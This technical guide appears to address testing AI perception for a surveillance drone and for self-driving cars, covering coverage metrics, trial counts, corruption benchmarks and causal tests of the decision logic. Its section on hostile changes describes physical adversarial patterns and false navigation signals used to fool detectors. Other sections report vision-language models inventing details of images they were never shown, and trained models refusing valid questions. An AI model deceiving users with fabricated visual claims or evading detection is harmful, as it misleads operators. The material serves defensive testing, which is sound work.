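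EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. NPA 2025-07 is therefore a draft for comment, and an applicant cannot certify a landing system against it. The practical difficulty for a test team is deciding which conditions a complete dataset contains.

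The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the international standards body ISO published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. According to LHP, an engineering company, it includes five kinds of dataset: training, validation, test, production and field monitoring. The list has no separate set that testers withhold from developers, but it includes data from actual use, which the manual's four kinds leave out.

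*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to apply the specification to perception data. The team treats a dataset much as safety engineers treat a physical part. They identify hazards that gaps in the data could cause, derive requirements from those hazards, and verify that the data meets the requirements. They cover collection, annotation, curation and maintenance, since a dataset can become unsafe at any of these stages. All of the authors work for Qualcomm, which sells chips for cars.

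Hawkins shows how to derive a score requirement from a safety analysis. The analysis starts with the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many images the car gets of each sign and the distance it needs to stop. The detector must therefore find signs in their correct location in 95% of frames taken within 80 m of the sign. A detector can meet this requirement and still miss some signs entirely. Suppose a test drive passes 100 signs and records 40 frames of each, 4,000 in total. A detector scores 95% if it misses every sign in two frames, which still lets the car stop at all of them, but it also scores 95% if it misses five signs in all 40 frames, and the car then drives through those five. Testers should therefore report missed signs as well as missed frames.

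### Covering combinations of conditions

A test set can be large and still lack the conditions that cause errors. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that test cases for automated driving should cover all the essential situations within the stated operating conditions. In combinatorial testing, testers measure this coverage by dividing the conditions into factors, giving each factor a few levels, and counting the combinations that appear in the data.

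For the drone, the factors might be terrain, light, weather, viewing angle and concealment, with three levels each. These give 3⁵ = 243 full combinations. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the formula for smaller combinations, where n is the number of factors, v the number of levels and t the number of factors in each combination:

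C(n, t) × vᵗ

Here C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n. For pairs, this gives 10 × 9 = 90 combinations of values. Each test covers ten of them, one for each pair of its five factors, so as few as 11 well-chosen tests can cover all 90.

The case for testing pairs of parameters comes from conventional software. Studies that Kuhn and colleagues cite found that one or two parameters cause most failures, and that progressively fewer failures require three or more. Experienced engineers still miss some pairs. One set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software did not cover every pair. At Bombardier Transportation, manually written tests covered an average of 78.6% of pairs and 57% of three-way combinations.

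An accident can depend on a combination of two conditions. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, mention a crash in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A test set with only white trucks under dark skies and red trucks under bright ones would include both conditions but not their combination.

Coverage may help predict how well a model performs on new data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes a study in which researchers trained one aircraft detector on aerial images from southern California and another on images from the north, then tested each in the other region. The southern detector performed worse in the north, but the northern detector's performance did not drop in the south. The northern images contained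 98% of the combinations in the southern ones, while the southern images contained only 88% of those in the north. Dataset size does not explain the result, because the southern set had about 22,000 images and the northern set only 10,000 (SERC, 2020).

The study shows that coverage matched the direction of the drop in one pair of regions, but it can't show how large a drop to expect from a given gap. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, note that in other results the usefulness of coverage depends strongly on the dataset. They tested six datasets and found that coverage better distinguished correct from incorrect classifications when they first transformed the data with metric learning, which learns a suitable measure of similarity between examples.

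The choice of factors matters too. In another experiment, Lanus and colleagues left some conditions out of the training data for a detector that finds aircraft in overhead images, then compared its results on those conditions with its results on conditions they had included. They found statistically significant differences for image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day. They found a difference for season only in recall, and none for the camera's angle from vertical. Angle could still matter, because its effect may have been too small to detect or the range of angles too narrow. Even so, a team would have struggled to guess in advance which factors mattered most. A team can also reach 100% coverage and learn nothing about the effect of dust if nobody listed dust as a factor.

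A deeper problem with carrying the method over from conventional software is that a trained model can fail inconsistently on the same combination. Conventional software usually fails every time a faulty combination occurs, so one test is enough to expose the fault. A trained model may detect a truck in snow at dusk once and miss the next three. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about training, where a single example of a combination may not influence a model at all. They varied how unevenly the combinations appeared in the training data for several classical learning algorithms. As the imbalance grew, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. The pilot study used one dataset and did not test deep neural networks.

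Some researchers measure coverage inside the model instead, by recording which artificial neurons the test images activate. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports that preliminary experiments found no significant correlation between such measures and performance. It also warns that a high value may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. Factors such as weather and angle, by contrast, describe the conditions in which the drone has to fly. The manual gives comparing test data with the operational environment on such factors as an example of a criterion for adequate testing.

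### How many trials are enough

Suppose the detector finds the truck in every one of n independent trials. If its true reliability were 99%, the probability of such a perfect run would be 0.99ⁿ. For n = 299,

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

which is just under 5%. No failures in 299 trials therefore supports a reliability of at least 99% with 95% confidence. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials.

The result applies to the mix of conditions in the trials. If only six of the 299 trials took place in snow at dusk, six successes support a reliability of only 61% in those conditions, because a system that reliable would pass all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Running 299 trials for each of the 243 combinations would take 72,657 trials. Eleven tests can cover every pair of conditions, and 299 can support a figure for overall reliability, but neither set is enough to show 99% reliability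 in each condition. Teams have to decide which conditions are dangerous enough to need 299 trials of their own.

Successive video frames are not independent trials. A camera that records 30 frames a second for ten seconds produces 300 frames of one truck, in the same light and from nearly the same angle. If the detector finds the truck in the first frame, it will probably find it in the second. When every two frames have the same correlation ρ between their results, a common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

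n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the 300 frames provide about as much information as 1.1 independent trials, and even with ρ = 0.1, they provide less than 10 trials would. A contractor who reports 300 frames without a miss as proof of 99% reliability may have tested the detector on only one truck.

The simplest remedy is to count each pass over a truck as one trial. If the team needs a confidence interval for recall, it can use the bootstrap. To do this, the team draws whole flights at random from the test, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, calculates the recall, and repeats the process thousands of times to see how much the result varies. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* resamples whole engines in the same way, which keeps related measurements together. The bootstrap doesn't help if the detector never failed, because every draw then gives a recall of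 100%. With either method, 299 flights over the same truck provide little evidence about other trucks.

Testers also need new evidence for each new version of the model. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists frequent configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. The department's manual adds that training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models. The 299 successes are direct evidence only for the model that flew. If developers retrain it the next day, the team can at most argue that the new one is similar.

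### A changed viewpoint

In December 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that performed poorly on a view its training data lacked. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view, then several missiles in data from a different sensor that pointed almost straight down. Simpson said that it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but was confident that it was right 90% of the time (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, summarised that month in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021).

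The 90% was the program's own confidence, although the headline suggests it was a test score. By the measure in the worked example, the program was overconfident by 0.65. If most of its individual confidence values were near the 90% average, raising the threshold to 0.8 would have removed few of the errors. Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle all changed at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the angle. Defense One doesn't give the number of trials or define "accurate" precisely. The case is better evidence that confidence can be unreliable when accuracy drops than that accuracy was 25%.

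*SeaDronesSee* (2021), a benchmark for finding people in open water in drone images, compared an ordinary detector with one that adapted to the camera's angle. The adapted detector's average precision was 3.1 points higher overall, but 9.2 points higher at acute angles and 6.4 points higher at medium angles, both of which were rare in the data. A team that looked only at the overall figure would have underestimated the improvement at rare angles.

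Changed conditions also affect systems already in service. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven, a US military system that identifies objects in imagery, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In adverse conditions such as bad weather, Maven identified fewer than 30% correctly. These figures predate the newest models, and Military Times doesn't say whether they refer to precision, recall or something else.

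*Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding such weaknesses before the system goes into use. The researchers trained models on sets of images with different mixes of conditions, such as season, time of day and location, and scored each model. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for untried mixes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They used these predictions to decide which images to collect next. In tests that included a search for aircraft in aerial images, this improved the models more than collecting images with randomly chosen conditions did. The method can only work with recorded conditions, so if the drone's image files don't include the camera angle, it can't recommend collecting more images from above.

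## Experiments that alter the input

Labelled test data can show that a detector fails without showing why. In the Air Force experiment that Simpson described, for example, too many things changed at once. Testers can avoid this with a controlled experiment, in which they change only one thing in a recording and run the model again.

Suppose the drone's detector finds 900 of 1,000 trucks in clear images, and 780 after software adds fog to the same images. Recall drops by 12 percentage points. Since every truck appears in both runs, testers can compare the results truck by truck, and might find that the detector lost 130 trucks and gained 10. Fog doesn't make trucks easier to see, so the 10 gains are probably borderline detections that any small change to the image could have reversed. Some of the 130 losses are probably borderline too. Using the same images twice also makes the measured drop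 more precise. If the trucks are independent, its standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 points for two separate sets of images.

Testers also need a control run, in which the images go through the editing software with the fog set to zero. If recall falls by 3 points in this run, then 3 points of the drop on the foggy images came from something other than fog, such as the compression the software applies when saving an image.

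### Degradation in graded steps

Testers usually add fog, blur or dirt in steps, because they want to know where performance starts to collapse. For fog, they can use the Koschmieder model, which mixes each pixel of a clear image with the colour of the fog:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t ≈ e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. A car 50 m away keeps 61% of its contrast when visibility is 300 m, 37% at 150 m, and 5% at 50 m. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Sakaridis and colleagues used this model to add fog to clear street photographs.

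*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied 16 types of corruption, each at three levels, to the camera and lidar recordings in nuScenes. Ten types are single faults or conditions, and the other six combine a camera fault with a lidar fault. The table shows some of the levels.

| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility in fog | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snowfall per hour | 5 mm | 35 mm | 70 mm |
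| Cameras lost, out of six | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lidar beams removed | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Angle error between camera and lidar | 1° | 2° | 3° |
| Probability that a frame freezes | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Six detectors ran on both the clean and the corrupted recordings. Each detector's score combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. For each type of corruption, the detector's average score over the three levels was divided by its clean score. Averaged over all 16 types, the detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their clean scores.

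IS-Fusion had the best score on clean data but was less robust than CMT. When the input was altered, its score fell from 74.0 to about 46 on average, 62% of its clean score. CMT's fell from 72.9 to about 49, or 67%. A team that chose between them on clean data alone would have picked the one that does worse, on average, on altered input.

The severity of an alteration matters as much as its type. In fog, the scores held steady at the first two levels and dropped sharply at the third, which fits the contrast figures above. A team that tested only down to 150 m of visibility would have concluded that fog hardly matters. Losing cameras or a large share of the lidar's returns had little effect separately, but the two losses together lowered the scores sharply.

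The overall average gives all 16 types equal weight. Nine of them include a lidar fault, so the average may understate how well a detector that depends heavily on lidar would perform in a fleet where lidars rarely fail. The benchmark also leaves out glare and dirt on the lens. A team should weight the results by how often it expects each condition, and add tests for any that are missing.

Earlier benchmarks include nuScenes-R, which focuses on camera and lidar failures, and MultiCorrupt, which has ten types of degradation. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns that such benchmarks differ in how they produce each corruption and how severe it is. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that its detector lost only 4.6 points on another corrupted version of nuScenes, keeping 94% of its clean score. This detector may be better than the six in *MSC-Bench*, but much of the gap could come from milder corruption.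 A supplier's claim that a detector "keeps 94% of its performance in bad conditions" therefore means little unless the supplier specifies the conditions.

Average precision can also understate the effect of an altered input. Suppose fog lowers the confidence of every box by a quarter, so that trucks correctly detected at 0.6 drop to 0.45. Average precision does not change, but a drone that only reports detections above 0.5 stops reporting those trucks.

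If the drone's detector passes, the team knows that it tolerates this artificial fog at the levels and in the scenes tested. The result applies to real fog only to the extent that the artificial fog resembles it.

### Artificial weather and real weather

The fog formula assumes fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog drifts in patches, wets the lens and scatters headlamp light. The formula also needs the distance to every point in the image. Software often has to estimate this distance, and an error in the estimate puts too much or too little fog on an object. Artificial snow may be added to an image of a dry road with sharp summer shadows, while real snow covers lane markings and changes how people drive.

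*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions. The correlation was 0.76 overall and 0.87 for snow, but only 0.27 between artificially changed brightness and real night scenes. Artificial fog also represented real fog poorly. The paper concludes that artificial corruption is a reliable way to compare models, though not for every condition.

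A high correlation does not guarantee an accurate prediction of the size of the drop. If every model loses 5 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, their scores in the two conditions correlate perfectly, but the prediction for any single model is far too optimistic. A drone team usually has one detector and needs to know the size of the drop to judge whether that detector is good enough.

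Training experiments give indirect evidence of how closely artificial fog resembles real fog. If the resemblance were close, training on artificial fog should help a detector in real fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained only on artificial fog did not convincingly outperform detectors trained in clear weather.

Developers can try to make artificial conditions more realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, compares its artificial rain and snow with real photographs, using two measures of appearance for each. It adjusts the effects until every level falls between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images. This rules out implausibly heavy or faint rain, but, as *CrowdCC* acknowledges, it does not show that the models that do best in artificial weather would also do best in real weather.

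Testing on real bad weather can check the artificial results, but real test sets are small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images. If a detector finds 80% of objects in 101 images with one object each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. That interval is narrow enough to show that an artificial test predicting 95% was wrong, but too wide to choose between two detectors that differ by 3 points. Teams can use a small real set to check the artificial fog, then use the artificial fog to compare many fog levels and scenes.

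### When only the change is known

Degradation tests need labels, because testers must know which trucks the detector should have found. Relation tests, which software engineers call metamorphic tests, check whether the output changes as it should when the image changes. If testers shift an image ten pixels to the right, every box should also move ten pixels to the right. If a box stays where it was or disappears, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Testers can tell this without knowing where the truck is, so they can run these tests on hours of unlabelled flight recordings.

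These relations could apply to the drone:

| Change | Required result | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the image 10 pixels right | Boxes move 10 pixels right | Trucks that the shift pushes off the edge |
| Mirror the image | Boxes appear in mirrored positions | Objects with a left and a right, such as road signs |
| Brighten the image by 5% | Boxes stay the same | Areas that were already pure white |
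| Move the drone's own position 100 m north | Reported truck positions move 100 m north | Reports that the software corrects using the map |
| Make the other aircraft's report an hour older | Uncertainty about that position grows | Objects that can't move, such as bridges |

The exceptions matter because a wrong relation produces false alarms. Testers also have to allow some tolerance, because many neural networks shrink the image internally, for example by a factor of 16, and a shift of ten pixels doesn't line up with that coarser grid. A box might then move by 9 or 11 pixels, which is harmless on a truck that spans 40. A shift that pushes the confidence below the threshold is more serious, because the truck then disappears from the drone's report.

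A detector can pass all the image tests in the table without finding any trucks. If it never draws a box, its output stays the same when the image is shifted, so no relation fails. A detector that marks every truck-sized rock also passes, provided its boxes move with the rocks. Passing shows that the detector is consistent, but testers still need labelled images to find out whether it is right. A failure is more informative because it proves the detector has made an error.

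The Department of Defense's manual lists two related techniques as examples of current test science. In differential testing, testers run similar implementations on the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. In fuzz testing, they generate random and unexpected inputs to look for weaknesses. Differential testing has the same limitation as comparing two sensors, since both detectors may miss the same truck.

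### Taking the input away

Testers can also remove an input. If they black out the drone's camera and the drone still reports the truck in the same place, the position must have come from another source, perhaps the hour-old report in the data feed.

A system may stay accurate when one input is degraded because it barely uses that input. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a detector with a mean average precision of 0.674 using cameras and lidar together and 0.645 using lidar alone. The loss of only about 4% is reassuring if the concern is broken cameras, but it also shows that the cameras add very little to this score. Losing the lidar is much worse. The best method in the same comparison reached only 0.35 with cameras alone. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) likewise found that corrupted lidar data hurt every model it tested more than corrupted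 camera images did. So when a combined system does well with fog in its camera images, the team should check that it was using the camera images at all.

The same test is important for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The department's manual doesn't cover them, but a team might well use one to describe images from a drone's camera. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described details of the missing image, without any sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. One gave a licence plate number. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described missing images in this way 90% to 100% of the time.

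The researchers also ran four models on six public benchmarks with and without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without them. This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. For example, on yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images and 50% without them keeps 63% of its accuracy, even though random guessing would also be right 50% of the time.

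The effect remains after correcting for guessing. The table uses counts from Asadi and colleagues for three benchmarks. The last column corrects both accuracies by subtracting the share that blind guessing would get right, which is one in four for MMMU-Pro and one in five for the other two.

| Model and benchmark | Right without images | Right with images | Share kept | Share kept, beyond guessing |
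|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 48% | 76% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 44% | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 44% | 62% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MMMU-Pro | 45% | 81% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 38% | 78% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MicroVQA | 32% | 69% | 47% | 25% |

Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their counts contradict this in the last two rows, unless those counts come from a different run. Still, a quarter to a half of the models' above-chance accuracy did not require an image. Some of that accuracy comes from legitimate reasoning, since a medical question may include the patient's history, but it isn't evidence that the model can see.

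Some benchmarks reveal their answers in subtler ways. A small text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, so a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

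As a remedy, the researchers propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of the three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15%, which is worse than guessing. The deletion probably explains part of this, because it keeps only questions that every model had answered wrongly without the image. As the researchers say, the cleaned scores can rank the compared models but do not measure any model's visual ability.

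*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal test with newer models and added a test with wrong images. When the image was blank or wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of the questions without expressing doubt, and GPT-5.4 about 97%. These figures may be too high because the automated judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty, so a model that described the wrong image without expressing doubt could count as a failure. When the researchers told the models to check whether the image fitted the question, the rates fell to about 15% and 24%. Several weaker models improved much less, and one did not improve at all.

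Training can reduce unsupported answers, but it can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on blank and wrong images, with a refusal as the right answer. The share of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But when they trained one model four times with different random starting points, it refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with a good image, depending on the run. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray. The equivalent for the drone would be an old frame from a similar valley, so testers should swap images as well as blank them out.

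There may be more than one cause. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model sometimes answers from patterns in the text and sometimes forms an internal picture of an image that isn't there. If so, removing clues from the questions would fix only the first problem, but the paper has not yet shown that the two causes are separate. Its method included a relation test that reworded each question four times without changing its meaning. For some questions, the model seemed to depend on the image under one wording but not under another.

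*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 20,498 question-answer pairs about road scenes, covering clean images, corrupted images and text alone. A team can use it to test whether a model's answers get worse as the image degrades. If the answers are just as good with text alone, the model did not need the image to produce them.

If the answers get much worse without the image, the model was using it, though perhaps not the right part of it. A detector might report a truck because it recognises a track leading to a clearing. To check, testers can paint over the truck in the image and leave the track. If the detector still reports a truck, it was relying on the surroundings.

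### Hostile changes

A degradation test measures average performance over a range of changes, such as different levels of fog. In a hostile test, testers look for the single worst change, because an opponent can choose the one that does the most harm. Suppose the detector finds a truck under 99% of randomly chosen paint patterns. That is an excellent average, but an opponent who can try 1,000 patterns on a similar detector should find about ten that hide the truck, and needs only one.

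The Department of Defense's manual requires live fire testing to include evasion, which is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system give wrong results. It also requires the testing to consider the sensors as a possible target of attack. The manual doesn't specify how strong the attacks should be or how long testers should keep trying. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends adversarial testing.

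Laboratory results often overstate what an attack can do outdoors. Testers can set every pixel exactly on a computer, but a physical pattern has to work despite printing errors, changing light, motion blur and different viewing angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A neural network misclassified the sign in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The network didn't have to find the sign in a street scene before classifying it, so the result doesn't show that a complete self-driving system would have failed to stop.

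Distance also limits such patterns. At 2 km, the truck in the drone's image is about 11 pixels long, and fine detail in the paint disappears. At 200 m, it is about 110 pixels long and the detail is visible. A pattern could therefore fail at long range but work at short range, so testers need to try it at several distances. Outdoor trials can also make an attack look weaker than it is if the team tries only one pattern on one cloudy afternoon.

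Interference with ships around the Gulf already provides plenty of evidence about false sensor signals outside the laboratory. Testers can replay false positions into the drone's navigation software without transmitting anything, and check whether the software detects the conflict with its other sensors. They should include smooth false tracks as well as sudden jumps. A replay bypasses the receiver, which needs a separate test with real signals in a shielded room.

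One successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less, since a more skilled team might have succeeded. The test report should therefore record what the attackers knew about the model, how many attempts they made and under what conditions. The rule that 299 successes in a row support 99% reliability doesn't apply to attacks, because it holds only if future inputs resemble the test inputs, and an opponent will look for ones that don't.

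## Records and interventions inside the decision logic

A drone can detect a truck but fly towards it for another reason, such as an hour-old report that gives the same position. Correct perception followed by a correct action therefore does not prove that the first caused the second. To test for a causal link, testers record the processing between the sensor and the motors, then change part of it and see whether the action changes.

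### What to record

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems calls this kind of recording "cognitive instrumentation". It recommends building logging tools into the system to capture sensor readings, its internal picture of the environment and the steps that led to each decision. For the drone, the record for each moment would contain the image, the object list, the options with their scores, and the choice. Testers would add the ground truth afterwards.

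The table shows such records from three invented flights. In all three, the truck stood 400 m ahead, in plain view.

| Flight | Perceived picture | Scores of the options | Choice | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Truck at 400 m, confidence 0.85 | Approach 0.7, search on 0.2, report 0.1 | Approach | None |
| B | No truck | Search on 0.8, approach 0.1, report 0.1 | Search on | Perception |
| C | Truck at 400 m, confidence 0.85 | Search on 0.6, approach 0.3, report 0.1 | Search on | Decision logic |

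Flights B and C look the same from the ground because the drone flies past the truck in both. The records show a need for a better detector in B but not in C.

To fill in the last column, testers need to know which choices were acceptable given the picture, and there may be several. In *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment*, Watanabe and Wolf (2018) give the example of a car that may either brake or change lanes when an obstacle ahead of it suddenly stops. A test that accepted only one of these would wrongly fail a car that did the other, so they suggest checking for violations instead, such as breaking a traffic rule. They also propose testing perception on recorded data from real sensors and testing decision-making separately in a simulator, which then doesn't need realistic images.

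Recording everything takes a lot of storage. An uncompressed colour image of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels takes up 36 megabytes, so at 30 images a second a 20-minute flight produces about 1.3 terabytes. Recording a list of 50 objects for each image, at 100 bytes per object, would add only about 180 megabytes over the same flight. A team can therefore keep every object list and save full images only around important moments, but it risks losing images that would explain an unexpected event.

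The guidebook lists data overload, added complexity and specialised engineering among the drawbacks of cognitive instrumentation. It also states that "resources are lacking" for such instrumentation and refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI. To get these records, a program will probably have to build the tools itself. It should ask for them in the contract because they are hard to add to a finished system.

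### Giving the decision logic the true picture

The most direct way to separate perception from the decisions that follow it is to replace the system's perceived view of its environment with the true one. For the drone, this experiment has four steps.

1. Testers prepare 100 missions in a simulator and fix everything that could vary between runs, such as the truck's route, the weather and the random numbers the software uses.
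2. They run each mission with the drone's own perception and count the successes.
3. They run the same missions again, but intercept the object list on its way to the decision logic and insert the simulator's true list.
4. They compare the two runs of each mission.

Suppose the drone succeeds in 70 of 100 missions with its own perception and in 90 with the true list. On the simplest reading, perception accounts for 20 points of failure (90 − 70), and the decision logic and everything after it account for the remaining 10 (100 − 90). The paired results contain more detail than these totals.

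| | Succeeds with true list | Fails with true list |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with own perception | 68 | 2 |
| Fails with own perception | 22 | 8 |

In two missions, the drone succeeded with its own, imperfect picture but failed with the correct one. Testers should examine these missions individually, because a perception error may have helped by accident. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 11 to 29 points, so 100 missions are enough to show that perception matters but not to measure precisely how much.

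The true list has to be a fair replacement for the detector's output. If it includes a truck behind a hill, the experiment counts the truck as a detector error even though no camera could have seen it. If the true list arrives instantly while the real detector takes three seconds, some of the 20 points come from the delay. Testers can measure that part separately by delaying the true list by three seconds.

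### Why the points may not add up

The split between 20 and 10 depends on which part the testers replace first. Suppose they restore the drone's own perception and replace the decision logic with something much better, such as an expert pilot who works only from the drone's object list. Success rises from 70 to 85, and then to 100 when they replace the perception too.

| | Own decision logic | Expert decisions |
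|---|---|---|
| Own perception | 70 | 85 |
| True object list | 90 | 100 |

Replacing perception first attributes 20 points to perception and 10 to the decisions, whereas replacing the decisions first attributes 15 to each. The splits differ because some missions could be rescued by either change. For example, the detector might miss the truck on the first pass when a better search route would have given it a second look. If no mission needs both changes, 15 failures require better perception, 10 require better decisions, and either change would fix the other 5. Testers who report a single split should say which part they replaced first.

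Designers also adapt the decision logic to the perception system they have. If the detector often mistakes rocks for trucks, they may make the drone wait for three detections in a row before it approaches. When the drone receives the true list of objects instead, the wait only wastes time and makes some missions fail. Testers then attribute those failures to the decision logic, even though designers added the wait because the detector is unreliable.

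### Published results

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) reports this comparison for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The same planner drove 219 routes with a low-compute perception system and with true information from the simulator. The driving score, which is the share of the route completed minus penalties for traffic infractions, was 4.2 points lower with the low-compute system (95% interval 1.7 to 6.8). Giving that system full-resolution images recovered only 0.9 points (interval −0.6 to 2.5, which includes zero). An engineer who saw only the 4.2-point difference might have bought a better camera for little benefit.

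Some of the loss in such an experiment may come from the simulator. *RECAST* (2026) found that one planner's outcomes, when it worked from rendered camera images, changed with how the simulator drew the other road users. Rendering errors can change a decision, which changes the images the car receives next. A true object list bypasses the rendered images, so researchers using one for comparison can mistake poor rendering for poor perception.

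*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses records, without any substitution, to work out which part of a driving system caused a crash. The system tested was Pylot, which has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Comparing every module with the truth would count inherited errors against the later modules, so *MoDitector* compares each predicted path with the object's true path shifted by the perception error. It checks the planned path only against objects the system itself had detected and predicted. A crash counts against a module if only that module made an error shortly beforehand.

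Most crashes do not meet this condition. Two earlier testing tools produced 363 crashes, and 237 (65%) could not be attributed to a single module, typically because several modules had errors. Errors without a crash are also common. When Wang and colleagues distorted the perceived boxes by up to 10% in 100 runs that had gone normally, about 3% of the runs failed. With distortions of up to 50%, about 19% failed. Counting perception errors in a log therefore greatly overstates how many crashes they cause.

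The choice of modules also determines which faults testers can find. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which tests agents that navigate using images and written instructions, has separate checks for perception, memory, planning and decisions. The drone could need a memory check too. If it detects a truck, loses sight of it behind a tree and forgets it, a test that scores the detector image by image will not reveal the fault.

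### Systems with no object list

Substituting true values for a system's perception output requires a place to insert them, and a system trained end to end may not have one. In such a system, a single network turns camera images into a planned path or steering commands. Some of these networks also draw boxes around objects, but the part that plans the path may not use the boxes. Replacing them with correct ones could then have no effect on the driving, and accurate boxes would not show that the car uses them to drive.

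Reading the network directly is also impractical. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. Researchers have developed several indirect methods.

A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on the output. One way to make it is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. People tend to trust a map that highlights a recognisable object, whether or not it reflects what the network does. If the drone turns left and the bright area covers the truck, testers may therefore conclude that the truck caused the turn even if it didn't.

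Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and made the heat maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed. These methods mostly trace edges in the image, so they would outline a truck even for a network that can't recognise one. Plain gradients, the method described above, passed. A team can run the same check on its own network in an afternoon, but a map that passes can still mislead in other ways.

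A probe tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. Testers run the network on several thousand images, half of them with a truck within 100 m, and save the activity of one layer, which might be 512 numbers per image. They train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell from those numbers whether a truck is near, and test it on new images. If it is right 95% of the time, the layer contains the information, but the network might not use it. A probe could probably also tell morning from afternoon, even if the time of day has no effect on where the drone flies.

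To find out whether the network uses the information, testers change its activity directly. They can take the average activity for images with a truck, subtract the average for images without one, and add the difference while the network processes an image of an empty field. If the drone then flies towards the empty spot, that activity influences its decisions. Testers should also test a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance might make the drone swerve.

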